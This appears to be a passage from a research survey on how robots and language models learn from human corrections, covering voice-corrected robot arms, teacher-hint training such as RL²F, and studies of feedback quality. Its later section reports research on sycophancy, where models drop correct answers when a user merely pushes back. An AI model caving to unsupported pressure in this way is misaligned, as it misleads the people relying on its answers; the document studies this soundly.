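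In Chen, Jain and colleagues' *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), each person's own corrections carried over from one task to the next. Six people first taught a robot arm to place a cup upright on a table, and the system turned their corrections into written rules and code. When the next task was to place a box upright on a shelf, using the stored rules and code reduced the average number of requests for a correction from 4.67 to 0.83 per trial. Three of the six people didn't need to correct the robot at all.

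The six people might have become better teachers by the second task, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In another condition, where nobody was allowed to correct the robot on the second task, it failed for all six people without the stored material and succeeded for four with it. Most of this material came from advice about how to do the task, such as "grasp the cup from the top". The robot needed fewer corrections even though it had learned little about what people wanted, since the goal had been clear from the beginning.

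Counts of turns or corrections are hard to compare between studies. In *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), 12 people worked with a robot to find objects whose location they didn't know either. They succeeded in 96% of 75 trials but took an average of 6.3 turns, and this number did not fall significantly with practice. Many of those turns presumably went into locating the objects. Woods and Seifi (2026), in *SkillComposer*, found that 12 novices could program a simulated care robot with less effort when the system reused code from earlier requests. A second language model also checked each program before it ran, which may have saved people some corrections as well.

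*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) is more informative about goals. In one of its tasks, a robot arm carrying coffee across a table should keep away from electronic devices, but it starts without this preference. After the correction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model edits the list of things the robot's reward function can take into account. The model can add the laptop, widen that entry to all electronics, and drop an irrelevant bowl. This addresses the problem Bobu and colleagues identified, that a robot can't learn a preference its list of possible goals leaves out.

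The robot learned the intended reward after one or two corrections prepared by the researchers. Twelve participants then typed five corrections in a row for each method they tried, and the robot also learned the reward from these by the end of the sequence. The system uses corrections to determine which features matter and demonstrations to determine how much each one matters, so it ignores the degree in a correction such as "Stay even further away from the laptop". It also struggles with unusual personal preferences because it relies on a language model's common sense to interpret what people mean.

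Most of these studies compare a robot that has stored or learned from corrections with one that has not. Chen and colleagues also varied who gave the corrections. On eight tasks with a real arm, their system got up to five corrections per task, either from an expert or from a model that could see camera images. It then performed each task ten times. Average success was 81% after the expert's corrections and 38% after the model's. The two sources did equally well on two simple tasks, moving a banana and a block, but the expert did better on harder ones, such as taking bread out of a cluttered box. The researchers attribute the expert's advantage partly to problems that are hard to see in an image, such as the gripper releasing an object too far above the table.

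## Language models trained on simulated lessons

Lessons from human teachers, such as those Liang and colleagues used, are slow to collect. Two Google DeepMind papers from February 2026 replace the human teacher with a second language model, which can give as many lessons as there are problems to teach. Klissarov and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with language feedback (RL²F), after Duan and colleagues' RL². Cook and colleagues call theirs social meta-learning. The teams share several members, and their methods are nearly the same.

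### How a problem becomes a lesson

Both methods start from math or coding problems whose answers a program can check. The student model attempts a problem. If the answer is right, the dialogue ends and the student receives a reward of 1. If it is wrong, a teacher model with access to the solution or the test results writes a hint about the error without revealing the answer, and the student tries again. If the student runs out of turns, it receives no reward.

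This *privileged teacher* doesn't have to be more capable than the student, because it has information the student lacks. It can even be a copy of the same model. Cook and colleagues found that a stronger teacher gave more useful hints during testing, but that training with one made little difference.

In the inner loop, the student revises its answer in light of the dialogue so far. The outer loop is reinforcement learning across thousands of problems. Cook and colleagues run eight dialogues on each problem and score dialogue k by comparing its reward with those of the whole group:

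A_k = (r_k − mean(r)) / std(r).

Training then makes the student's responses more likely if they come from dialogues with a positive score, and less likely otherwise. For example, if two of the eight dialogues succeed, they score about 1.7 each and the six failures score about −0.6. In practice, each extra turn also reduces the reward by 30%, which favors students that need fewer hints. If all eight fail, the student learns nothing from the problem because there is no success to compare the failures with. Hints make this less common, so they help with training besides teaching the student to use hints.

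Klissarov and colleagues checked whether the teacher gave away the answers, which would make the method pointless. They searched the teacher's messages for the solution and also had a language model look for it, and these checks flagged 0.3% of cases. But a hint can solve much of the problem for the student without stating the answer. In one of their examples, the teacher tells the student exactly which term does not belong in its equation.

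### What the training changed

In one dialogue about a differential equation, the untrained Gemini 2.5 Flash received a hint, argued that it should stick with its answer, and submitted the same formula. After a second hint, it submitted the formula again, this time without reasoning. The trained version changed its answer after each of two hints and was right on the third attempt. Klissarov and colleagues attribute the difference to *in-context plasticity*, a model's capacity to change its output in response to new information in the conversation. They illustrate it with a few selected dialogues and don't report how often each model repeated itself.

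Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained only on mathematics, then tested with a teacher in three other domains. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | Untrained | Trained without dialogue | RL²F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (grid puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Average | 31.9 | 31.9 | 38.9 |

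Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers did not change the average, so the improvement probably comes from practice with dialogue. Linguini alone accounts for two-thirds of the improvement.

The researchers also ran ten tests that involve several turns but no teacher. The average score rose from 46.9 to 51.7, with large gains in finding a way through a maze (75 to 87.5) and in a word-grouping puzzle (53 to 72). Scores fell in code editing (21.3 to 18.7) and in a word-chaining game (36.5 to 35.5). Since these tests included no hints, the model must have learned something more general than how to use hints, perhaps how to use the results of its earlier moves. Gains were small in the two tests that depend most on what a person wants, which were eliciting a user's preferences (29.3 to 32.5) and recommending movies (69.3 to 69.6).

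Cook and colleagues trained a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, on 2,000 competition math problems with at most four turns each. In testing, it kept improving for up to ten turns, much as GPL kept improving beyond the five corrections it had trained with. To check whether the improvement came only from more practice, they trained another copy on single answers with four times as many attempts per problem. The two models did about equally well on the first attempt, but the copy fell further behind with each round of hints.

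They also measured the loss on the correct answer after each hint,

−log p(correct answer | problem and dialogue so far).

This number is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct answer. It fell steadily over the dialogue in a model trained to imitate successful ten-turn lessons, but showed no clear trend in the untrained model. This comes close to directly measuring how much information a student gets from each hint, although it measures uncertainty about the answer, not about what anyone wants.

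### What the hints contain

Nearly all of these lessons start from a completely specified problem. The student knows that the person wants the correct answer, so a hint doesn't need to clarify the goal. A math problem usually isn't missing any facts either, because the answer follows from the statement. The hint gives the student a reasoning step that it failed to find. In Xu, Zhao and colleagues' terms, the hint adds usable information for a model of limited ability, even though an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from it.

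Another experiment by Klissarov and colleagues supports this reading. They trained the student to predict the teacher's hints as well as to answer, without showing it the solution. During testing, the student did better with hints it wrote itself than with hints from the privileged teacher, so it didn't need the teacher's private knowledge. This could hardly happen if the hints conveyed a personal preference, because a robot can't work out which drawer someone wants the scissors in by criticizing its own behavior.

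The paper has one example about intent, in which a user tells two commercial models to "be concise" after a long explanation. One shortens the explanation, while the other leaves it unchanged and promises to be concise from then on. The instruction could mean either, though the user probably wanted the first. A checker of math answers can't reward a model for working out which one the user meant.

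### How much comes from trying again

A student in these lessons gets several attempts and succeeds if any of them is correct. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of dialogue to measure how much of the improvement the extra attempts explain. The study tested 13 open-weight models, including the newer Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families, with up to ten attempts per problem. The table shows the models' gains, in percentage points, from the first attempt to the tenth.

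| Test | Retries only | Model's own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retries alone account for 43% to 56% of the gain with the best teacher. A student gets another attempt only after a wrong answer, so the first column presumably also includes the benefit of knowing that the last answer was wrong. The remaining half or so is a rough estimate of what the teacher's words contribute. It is probably too high, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results.

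The choice of student explained 77% to 97% of the variation in gains, and the choice of teacher explained only 1% to 12%. Students that did equally well on the first attempt could also differ widely in how many of their failures they later fixed. Both findings suggest that gains are limited by the ability to use feedback, which is a good reason to train it.

The teachers in the table did not have the solutions. When Cupiał and colleagues gave teachers the answers, success on Linguini after ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%, while the benefit on the other tests was small. RL²F also helped most on Linguini, so the trained model may have been making better use of the teacher's knowledge as well as its retries.

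Another possible explanation is that plasticity could raise the score even if the hints were empty, because a model that has learned to change its answer gets more chances to be right than one that repeats the same mistake. Klissarov and colleagues don't report a test with empty hints, and Cupiał and colleagues didn't study models trained to use feedback.

Feedback during training can also improve a model that gets no feedback in use. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher only when all eight of a model's attempts at a problem have failed. The teacher, GPT-4o, describes what went wrong, the model tries eight more times, and training uses the result only if at least one new attempt succeeds. On eight tests without feedback, this raised a small Qwen3 model's average score from 50.3 to 68.4, compared with 61.2 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Using a frozen copy of the model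 as the teacher still gave 65.6.

Li and colleagues also tested their model on university-level theorems with several rounds of feedback, and it led at every round. But it already led a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by 55.8 to 49.9 before the first round of feedback, so its lead in later rounds doesn't show that it had become better at using corrections.

### Problems revealed piece by piece

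Agents face a different difficulty when the person leaves out information. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, created a set of tests for this, Lost-in-Conversation, by splitting complete problems into pieces. One problem begins with the question "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Over the following turns, a simulated user adds that Jay is getting ready to fight his sister, makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

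Across six kinds of task, 15 models scored an average of 90% when given the full problem at once and 65% when given it in pieces. With the pieces, the models tended to guess the missing details, give a full solution too early, and then rely on it too heavily. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will give three hours, and it then has to abandon that answer to reach the correct one, five hours.

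In Cook and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 solved 92.0% of the math problems when they were given in full and 62.7% when they were given in pieces. Social meta-learning raised the second figure to 69.9%, recovering only about a quarter of the loss, although every problem in the training was complete. Training on single answers raised it only to 63.7%. After social meta-learning, the model solved 94.1% of the complete problems.

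Unlike GPL, the student could ask questions, which is a sensible response to an incomplete problem. Training with hints alone taught it to do this only slowly, so Cook and colleagues added an earlier stage called *Q-priming*. They replaced some of the student's wrong answers in collected dialogues with questions, most often in the early turns, and trained the student to imitate the edited dialogues. To make the questions useful, they let the model see the solution while writing them. After both stages, the student was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question on the split problems as before training, and it made far fewer premature attempts.

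Training directly on problems split across several messages works much better. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first taught models to wait or ask for details until a problem was complete. They then used each model as its own teacher. One copy was given the whole problem in a single message, and a second copy, given the problem in pieces, learned to match the first copy's probabilities for each word of the answer. In five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this recovered 75% to 100% of the drop in score caused by splitting math problems. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 44.7% to 71.7% on split problems, about the same as the 71.5% the original model scored with all the pieces in one message.

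By the last turn, the original model had all the facts it needed, since it could solve these problems when it received the same facts all at once. It failed because it did not use them properly.

Split problems test how well a model handles missing information better than ordinary math problems do, but they are an imperfect test of how well it works out what someone wants. Of the four pieces that follow Jay's question, only the target of 60 snowballs clarifies the goal, by defining "ready". Two others supply facts, and the one about the sister is irrelevant. The simulated user also mostly adds information, whereas a correction tells the model to change something it did.

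### Goals that change during the conversation

Both DeepMind methods assume that the goal stays the same throughout a dialogue, and Cook and colleagues leave changing goals to future work. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) later found that models did worse when users changed what they wanted, but that extra turns without a change did no harm. Fewer than 50 steps of reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems with changing requirements raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on such problems from 64.0% to 76.0%, without hurting its performance on ordinary problems.

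Models also have trouble when a user proposes a change and then rejects it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested this with simulated users and found that models often treated the rejected proposal as a requirement instead of carrying on as before. This failure is especially relevant to corrections, because a person may say "a bit to the left, no, leave it there", and the agent should then make no change. In the proposed remedy, which resembles that of Chen, Wu and Leskovec, a copy of the model that reads only the final version of the task teaches the copy that reads the whole conversation.

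These results are encouraging because the training was brief and the feedback was about what the user wanted. But the goals were simple to state, and a program could check whether the model had met them.

### What happens when the correction is wrong

In the DeepMind lessons, any feedback means that the last answer was wrong, but people sometimes object to correct answers. Klissarov and colleagues warn that greater readiness to revise could encourage *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Neither team reports testing its trained models with false corrections. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions the same risk for any model trained to respond to written critiques.

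The student may learn to resist wrong corrections because it is rewarded for the right answer, not for agreeing. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) trained models with partial solutions as hints and the same kind of reward, then tested them with misleading hints. Scores fell by at most 3.9 points on a hard math competition and 2.7 on an easier set of problems. But these models received the hints as help with a problem, which puts less pressure on them than a user disputing a finished answer.

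Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested that kind of pressure on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After a correct answer, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" The models gave up their correct answers 17% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. After a wrong answer, the user supplied a reference note with relevant evidence, and the models corrected themselves 54% to 64% of the time.

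The researchers then trained the models to update on good evidence, which is close to what the DeepMind lessons reward. This worked in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 7 of those 13 the model also became more likely to give in to unsupported pressure. Training models to resist pressure often made them less responsive to good evidence. On one fact-checking dataset, it made Llama 3.1 8B give in 33 points less often but also reduced its use of good evidence by about 50 points. Training on both goals at once helped, but not in every case. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviors, which may be why the two are hard to separate.

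These results suggest that the worry about sycophancy is justified, but they don't show that RL²F causes sycophancy. The models were small, and they were trained to prefer some responses over others instead of working through a series of attempts.

Measuring sycophancy by counting changed answers can also hide the difference between caving in and reconsidering, as Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They replayed conversations with 11 leading models about 760,000 times, with and without a line of pushback. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. The models most affected by a user who asserted the opposite answer were not generally the ones most affected by a user who only expressed doubt.

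Findings seem to conflict on challenges that give a model no new information, such as "Are you sure?" *Not One Belief* (2026) found that these challenges made models abandon correct answers but did not help them fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that such a challenge can lead a model to correct itself if it has room to reason before replying. The kind of question may explain some of the difference. *Not One Belief* studied short factual answers, which a model either remembers or doesn't, whereas a model can redo a calculation.

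Bad advice can hurt even more capable models. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2 step-by-step plans for four kinds of task. Good plans helped in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and misleading plans hurt in all 12. On math problems, Gemini solved 76.7% with no plan, 83.3% with a good one and 33.3% with a misleading one. Some other drops were as small as 2.3 points and could be due to chance. Models also tended to keep following a plan that started well and then went wrong.

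Wang and colleagues then tried to teach models to be selective. They gave a small Qwen3 model misleading plans paired with correct solutions, trained it to imitate the solutions, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the right answer. The table shows how much each kind of plan changed the model's score on the 2026 AIME, a math competition, compared with having no plan.

| Stage of training | Good plan | Misleading plan |
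|---|---|---|
| Before training | +13.3 | −20.0 |
| After imitation | −3.3 | −6.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | +6.7 | −16.7 |

Imitation taught the model to resist plans in general, including good ones. Reinforcement learning restored half the benefit of good plans but also most of the harm from misleading ones. The competition has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points and the smaller differences mean little. Training worked better with a larger model on a simulated shopping task, where it cut the harm from misleading plans from 9.8 points to 1.2. With a good plan, the model did almost as well as before (34.8 compared with 35.6). Good plans helped less than before, mainly because the model had become better at shopping without them.

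## Robots corrected by voice: how the systems work and what they achieved

A robot has to change how it moves to act on a correction, whereas a language model only has to write different text. The robot arms in this section need new motor commands 10 to 50 times a second, but the person speaks at most once every few seconds, so the system must keep generating commands between corrections. The designs differ mainly in where the spoken correction enters this process, which also affects what happens to the correction afterward.

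### Changing what a joystick does

In LILAC, the system that Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, built, the person and the robot control the arm together. The person names the task, for example "Pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", and then steers with a joystick. The joystick has two axes, but the gripper can move and rotate in six ways, so a small network decides what the axes do at each moment:

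a = z₁b₁ + z₂b₂.

Here z₁ and z₂ are the joystick's position, and a is the resulting change in the gripper's position and angle. The network computes the two directions b₁ and b₂ from the current state and the most recent sentence. If the book reaches the shelf at the wrong angle, the person says "tilt down a little bit". The network then computes new directions, so pushing the joystick left now rotates the gripper.

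In LILAC, the arm moves only while the person pushes, not in response to the sentence alone. The person decides how far "a little" is by how long they push, which avoids the problem that people mean different distances by the same words. To slow the arm, they can presumably push less.

The network learned from 50 demonstrations of five tasks, plus corrections that took less than two hours to collect. Cui and colleagues reduced the data needed by having GPT-3 sort sentences by whether their meaning depends on the surroundings. The meaning of "tilt down a little bit" does not, so the network ignores the state of the robot and the objects, and a single demonstration can teach the phrase for every situation.

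Cui and colleagues then had twelve students try three of the tasks, twice with each of three methods: LILAC, the same kind of joystick control without corrections, and a robot that worked alone from the instruction. Each method had 72 trials. LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage, and its lead was statistically significant for grasping the object, carrying it and finishing the task. But the students knew the goal and steered the robot, so the result shows that corrections gave them better control, without showing that the robot understood what they wanted. Some students did most of the task through corrections, moving the gripper along one axis at a time, which is close to ordinary remote control.

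LILAC keeps a list of the corrections so far, and the person can press a button to remove the latest one. But the network receives only the newest correction on the list, so, as Cui and colleagues point out, it can't interpret "no, the other way" or "undo that".

### Overwriting a command inside the robot

The robot can also steer itself if its software contains a command that a person can replace. In *RT-H*, Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a large vision-language model to choose each movement in two steps. The model first predicts a phrase such as "move arm forward" from the camera image and the task. It then computes the motor command from the image, the task and that phrase. A person who sees a mistake coming can enter "move arm left", which replaces the predicted phrase in the second step until the person changes it or hands back control.

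Software generated the training phrases from the robot's recorded movements in 100,000 demonstrations by naming the main directions of movement at each moment. This produced more than 2,500 different phrases. The model learned to adapt each phrase to the scene, so "move arm left" makes the robot place an oatmeal packet precisely above a bowl in one scene and fit a lid onto a jar in another.

The robot cannot act on "slower" in this way, because the phrases describe direction, rotation and the gripper, but not speed. The model sets the speed to suit the task and the scene. Belkhale and colleagues mention "move arm forward slowly" as a possible extension, but warn that more detailed phrases are harder to predict.

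In ten trials of each of eight kitchen tasks, such as closing a jar of pistachios, RT-H succeeded 40% of the time without help, compared with 25% for RT-2, an earlier model that does not predict intermediate phrases. When a person corrected RT-H's phrases during the task, its success rate was close to 100%. The researchers then collected 30 successful corrected runs per task and retrained RT-H to predict the person's phrases, which raised its success rate without help to 63%. Training RT-2 on a similar number of corrections given by remote control lowered its success rate from 25% to 13%. The remote-control movements may have been too unlike RT-2's earlier training data, whereas RT-H's corrected movements came from RT-H itself.

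RT-H's near-perfect result with a person correcting it shows that it could already make almost all the necessary movements, and that its failures came mostly from choosing the wrong one. The instructions were clear, so the corrections did little to clarify the goal. They also had no lasting effect unless the researchers retrained the model. Once the person handed back control, RT-H again chose phrases based on the current image and the original instruction, so it could repeat the mistake.

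*Yell At Your Robot* describes a robot that accepts corrections at a similar point but with a wider vocabulary, such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider". To create the training data, operators described each step aloud while controlling a two-armed robot remotely. They pressed one foot pedal before an ordinary step and another before a correction. The software discarded the movements just before each correction so that the robot would learn the recovery but not the mistake.

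When the robot works alone, its high-level policy takes up to four recent images, spaced one second apart, and outputs a command every four seconds. To interrupt, the person says "stop" or "pardon" and then gives a correction, which goes directly to the low-level policy. Neither policy receives a record of earlier corrections.

Shi and colleagues tested three tasks, running 20 trials of each task under each condition. The table shows the success rate for the whole task without corrections and the range of gains across the task's stages, in percentage points.

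| Task | Without corrections | Gain with live corrections | Gain after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing three items into a bag | 0% | 25–50 | 20–45 |
| Making trail mix from three ingredients | 20% | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Cleaning a sticky plate | 60% | 15–25 | 15–25 |

Retraining preserved much of the benefit, and the robot began to generate its own corrections, such as an instruction to open the gripper wider before another grasp. But even when a person who knew the goal could speak at any time, the robot packed all three items in at most half of the trials. Better information about the goal could not have prevented those failures. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress depends on the low-level policy.

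### Letting another model interpret the sentence

In the systems above, the person has to know which commands the robot can carry out. A remark such as "that's not trash" doesn't specify a movement. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) handles such remarks by passing them to a high-level vision-language model, which combines them with the camera images and writes a short command for a vision-language-action model (VLA). If the robot has just picked up a bowl to throw it away, the command might be to put it back down. The high-level model issues a new command every second, and immediately when the person speaks.

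Hi Robot learned to do this from invented conversations. The researchers divided recordings of the robot at work into short steps, then showed another vision-language model the scene and the step that came next. That model wrote something a person could have said that would make the step an appropriate response. For example, it might write "Can you add some lettuce for me?" for a step in which the robot picks up lettuce. Some of these remarks are corrections, but each training example teaches a single response to a single remark. The researchers also trained a separate high-level model for each kind of task.

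The researchers tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each command fit the person's request and the scene. On average, Hi Robot's commands were right over 40 percentage points more often than those of GPT-4o, which had no training on the robot's data. A version of Hi Robot trained without the invented conversations tended to ignore remarks such as "this is not trash", so splitting the work between two models does not fully explain the improvement.

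Hi Robot's memory is still short. Shi and colleagues describe the high-level model's input as the current images and the current prompt. After a remark such as "leave it alone", the person can signal that the robot may return to its previous command. This suggests that the remark temporarily replaces the task rather than adding a lasting exception to it. If the earlier command was to clear the whole table, it doesn't include an instruction to keep leaving the object alone.

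In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) developed a vision-language-action (VLA) model that can follow more kinds of command. They used software to relabel an existing set of recordings with nearly two million commands, which name a task or a step, give a movement such as "move left", or point to pixels in the camera image. A person could interrupt the robot with any of these, but had to wait at least two seconds between commands to avoid steering it continuously. Success was close to 100% on tasks that included unfamiliar objects and new arrangements.

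When the researchers limited the person to one kind of command, success fell, and the best kind depended on the problem. Pointing worked best for objects the robot could not recognize by name. Movement commands worked best when the task depended on where things were, partly because the robot responded to commands such as "move left" by moving toward an object in that direction instead of into empty space. How a person phrases a correction can therefore make the same goal easy or hard to achieve, even if each phrasing conveys the same information about it.

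The VLA has no record of earlier commands, but in another experiment Chen and colleagues replaced the person with Gemini 3.0, whose input included the images and commands so far. When pointing led the robot to the wrong banana, Gemini identified the failure and switched to movement commands. It did better when it could use all the kinds of command than when it could only name steps, although it had the same history in both cases. Earlier general-purpose models had done poorly in this role. In Shi and colleagues' tests for *Yell At Your Robot*, GPT-4V issued a command to lower a gripper that was already touching the table. Gemini's success suggests that a model not specially trained for the job can now provide a robot with a useful memory. But Gemini was correcting its own commands, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether it would use a series of corrections from a person equally well.

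### Coaching a new task

Some tasks have too many steps for a robot to work out from an instruction alone. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that a person can talk through such a task. For example, a person can coach the robot to put a sweet potato in an air fryer by saying "pick up the sweet potato", "open the air fryer" and so on. The training data contained no recordings of the robot doing this task, though other data showed similar appliances. π0.7 made much more progress with coaching than the company's earlier models, which generally could not follow the commands.

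The person here mostly supplies a plan, so success doesn't show that the robot can infer a plan from corrections. π0.7 receives several seconds of past camera images, but its prompt contains only the overall task and the latest step. Ai and colleagues later used the coaching sessions to train a high-level policy that also receives the earlier steps. On five tasks, this policy guided the robot about as well as the live coach had. The system therefore keeps track of earlier steps only when the policy replaces the coach.

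π0.7 also has an explicit control for speed. During training, each prompt could include the length of the recorded run, the quality of the work and whether the robot was making a mistake. Developers can then ask for fast, high-quality work by setting these labels. In the experiments, they set the speed once for each task, at a value typical of the faster training runs. A spoken "slower" would need some extra software to turn it into a new value, and the label describes the length of the whole run, so it is unclear how well changing it halfway through would work.

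### Turning a correction into a lasting rule

Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, store corrections without retraining the robot. When the robot is about to fail, the person takes control, shows it what to do, and explains the correction in words, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". The movement alone would not reveal which part of it mattered, and the words alone would not show exactly where the problem began. A vision-language model uses both to write a small program that assigns a cost to any arrangement of the relevant objects:

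C = gate × (correction + λ · task).

The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise. In this example, it might be 1 only while the robot is placing the mug. The correction term grows as the mug tilts, the task term favors progress, and λ sets their relative weight. The software checks that the rule gives a worse score to the robot's behavior just before the takeover than to the person's correction. If it doesn't, the vision-language model revises the rule.

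From then on, the system checks for situations where the rule applies and the predicted problem is serious enough. When it finds one, the VLA generates several short movements, another model predicts their results, and the robot carries out the one that scores best. The words don't immediately affect the motors, because the person has already fixed the problem by hand, but they can affect every later attempt.

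On three tasks with a real arm, the system learned from three to six corrections per task. It completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In a simulated task of placing a mug in a coffee machine, it reached 84% success after eight corrections, while retraining the VLA on corrections reached 28%. The simulated version had an advantage over real robots because it used the simulator's own physics to predict the results of each movement.

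Bahety and colleagues also tested whether a robot that had learned from a single correction to avoid a machine's steam handle would do so in new scenes. They steered it toward the handle in ten of them, and each time the system detected the danger and prevented the collision. This is good evidence that the rule did not depend on the original scene, but weaker evidence that the spoken explanation mattered, because none of their comparisons kept the demonstrated correction and removed only the words.

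The method can also write rules about properties that nobody listed in advance. Bobu and colleagues' robot arm, for example, had no way to represent whether a cup was upright. A vision-language model can use the explanation to add such a property, as long as it can be expressed in terms of where things are. The rules can't explicitly represent contact forces or properties that the cameras don't show. A rule that passes the checks may still be wrong, since several rules can fit the same few corrections.

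### Training and memory compared

None of these robot systems is a correction-following policy in the strict sense, meaning one that is trained to use a series of corrections and also keeps the series in its input.

| System | What the phrase changes | Training on corrections before use | Earlier corrections during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LILAC | What the joystick does | Yes, a small set | Listed, but not read together |
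| RT-H | The next movement | No, only phrases for ordinary movements | Forgotten |
| *Yell At Your Robot* | The command to the low-level policy | Yes, as single commands | Forgotten |
| Hi Robot | The high-level model's next command | Yes, invented remarks | Not kept as a series |
| Steerable policies | The command to the VLA | No, but many kinds of command | Kept only if a separate model does so |
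| π0.7 | The current step | No | Forgotten while a person is coaching |
| OopsieRecover | The cost of possible movements | No | Kept as rules |

RT-H, *Yell At Your Robot* and π0.7's high-level policy can later learn from corrections through retraining, but this doesn't prepare them to learn faster from the next person.

During a task, most of these systems treat the latest phrase as a new command. They resemble the version of GPL that kept only the latest correction, which did clearly worse than the full version. Dropping earlier corrections probably hurts the robots' performance less than it hurt GPL's, because the robots don't start over after every correction.

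The current state of the room shows what the robot has done, but not everything the person has said. From the room alone, the robot can't tell which direction "a bit more" refers to. "No, the other one" is easier to interpret while the camera shows the gripper above one of two cups, but the robot has to guess once the gripper has moved away. An instruction to leave something alone is even harder to recover from an image, because obeying it changes nothing. People can work around this by using complete sentences, such as "move a little further left", but then they have to keep track of the earlier instructions themselves.

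Forgetting earlier commands also has advantages. It keeps the input short, which matters when a large model has to choose movements many times a second. RT-H already makes two predictions for each movement, and Belkhale and colleagues avoid most of the resulting delay by predicting the phrase one step ahead. Forgetting also gives the newest command full weight, whereas GPL averaged it with all the earlier ones. When a person says "move away from the glass", an earlier command to move toward it should not weaken the new one.

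Spoken corrections improve safety most when people can give them before the robot completes a mistake. GPL received corrections only after an attempt ended, which is too late if the robot has already broken something. In the trail-mix task, people could tell the robot to adjust its scoop before it poured nuts onto the table. However, most of these studies measured completed tasks, not accidents or how quickly the robot responded. The steam-handle test is an exception, but it tested a stored rule rather than a spoken warning.

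### What a demonstration on one robot can establish

A successful demonstration shows that a particular phrase can produce a particular movement with that robot's hardware, camera positions and training data. When a person's commands bring success close to 100%, the result also shows that the robot already had the necessary skills and that its weak point was choosing its own commands. Neither result measures how often an ordinary user would find the right words. Chen and colleagues call the person in their test an "oracle" and use the result as an upper limit on what good commands can achieve. The people who corrected the robot in *Yell At Your Robot* had no background in robotics research, but Shi and colleagues say the same group collected the training data, so they may have known which phrases worked.

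The small number of trials is another limit. If a robot succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. A robot that succeeds in all of ten trials could still have a true rate of around 72%. RT-H's improvement from 40% to 63% is based on 80 trials per version and is unlikely to be due to chance, but its results for individual tasks are based on only ten.

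A phrase may also mean something different on another robot. RT-H's labels come from the directions its own arm moved, and some of LILAC's users said "rotate" or "tilt" from their own point of view while others used the robot's. Ai and colleagues showed that skills can transfer between robots. π0.7 folded shirts on a large two-armed robot that had never been trained to fold laundry, and succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as experienced human operators attempting the task on that robot for the first time. The experiment did not involve live corrections, so it doesn't show whether a person could correct both robots with the same words.

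Most of the comparisons with and without live corrections don't isolate the effect of the words, because the person also chooses when to intervene, and the interruption itself can help by making the robot stop and try again. Ai and colleagues provide stronger evidence, in one respect, that the words matter. They told π0.7 to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, the opposite of what its training data had always shown, and it often did so, which shows that an instruction can override a learned habit. To test a correction in the same way, researchers need to reverse its meaning while keeping its timing the same.

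## Controlled tests of whether robots use what a correction says

A robot that fails, receives a correction and then succeeds might have succeeded on the second try without it. Most VLAs choose their movements partly at random, so the same robot in the same scene can fail once and succeed the next time. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, measured how often this happens. They ran π0.5, a widely used VLA, on four simulated tasks, three times in each scene and without help. The three runs included both successes and failures in 39% to 60% of the scenes, depending on the task.

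The researchers also tested a small network that used no words. It took over the arm when the arm seemed to be stuck, steered it briefly and handed back control. In a task of hitting a block with a hammer, 63.5% of the runs that had failed without help succeeded with the network. But 43.2% succeeded when the researchers simply ran the robot again, so about two-thirds of the apparent rescues can't be credited to the network. On the other three tasks, the network had no detectable benefit, although 22% to 41% of the runs that had failed succeeded with it.

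Counting only rescued failures also hides the successes that a correction spoils. If b is the success rate without help, ρ is the share of failures that succeed with help, and β is the share of successes that fail with it, the change in the success rate is

ρ(1 − b) − βb.

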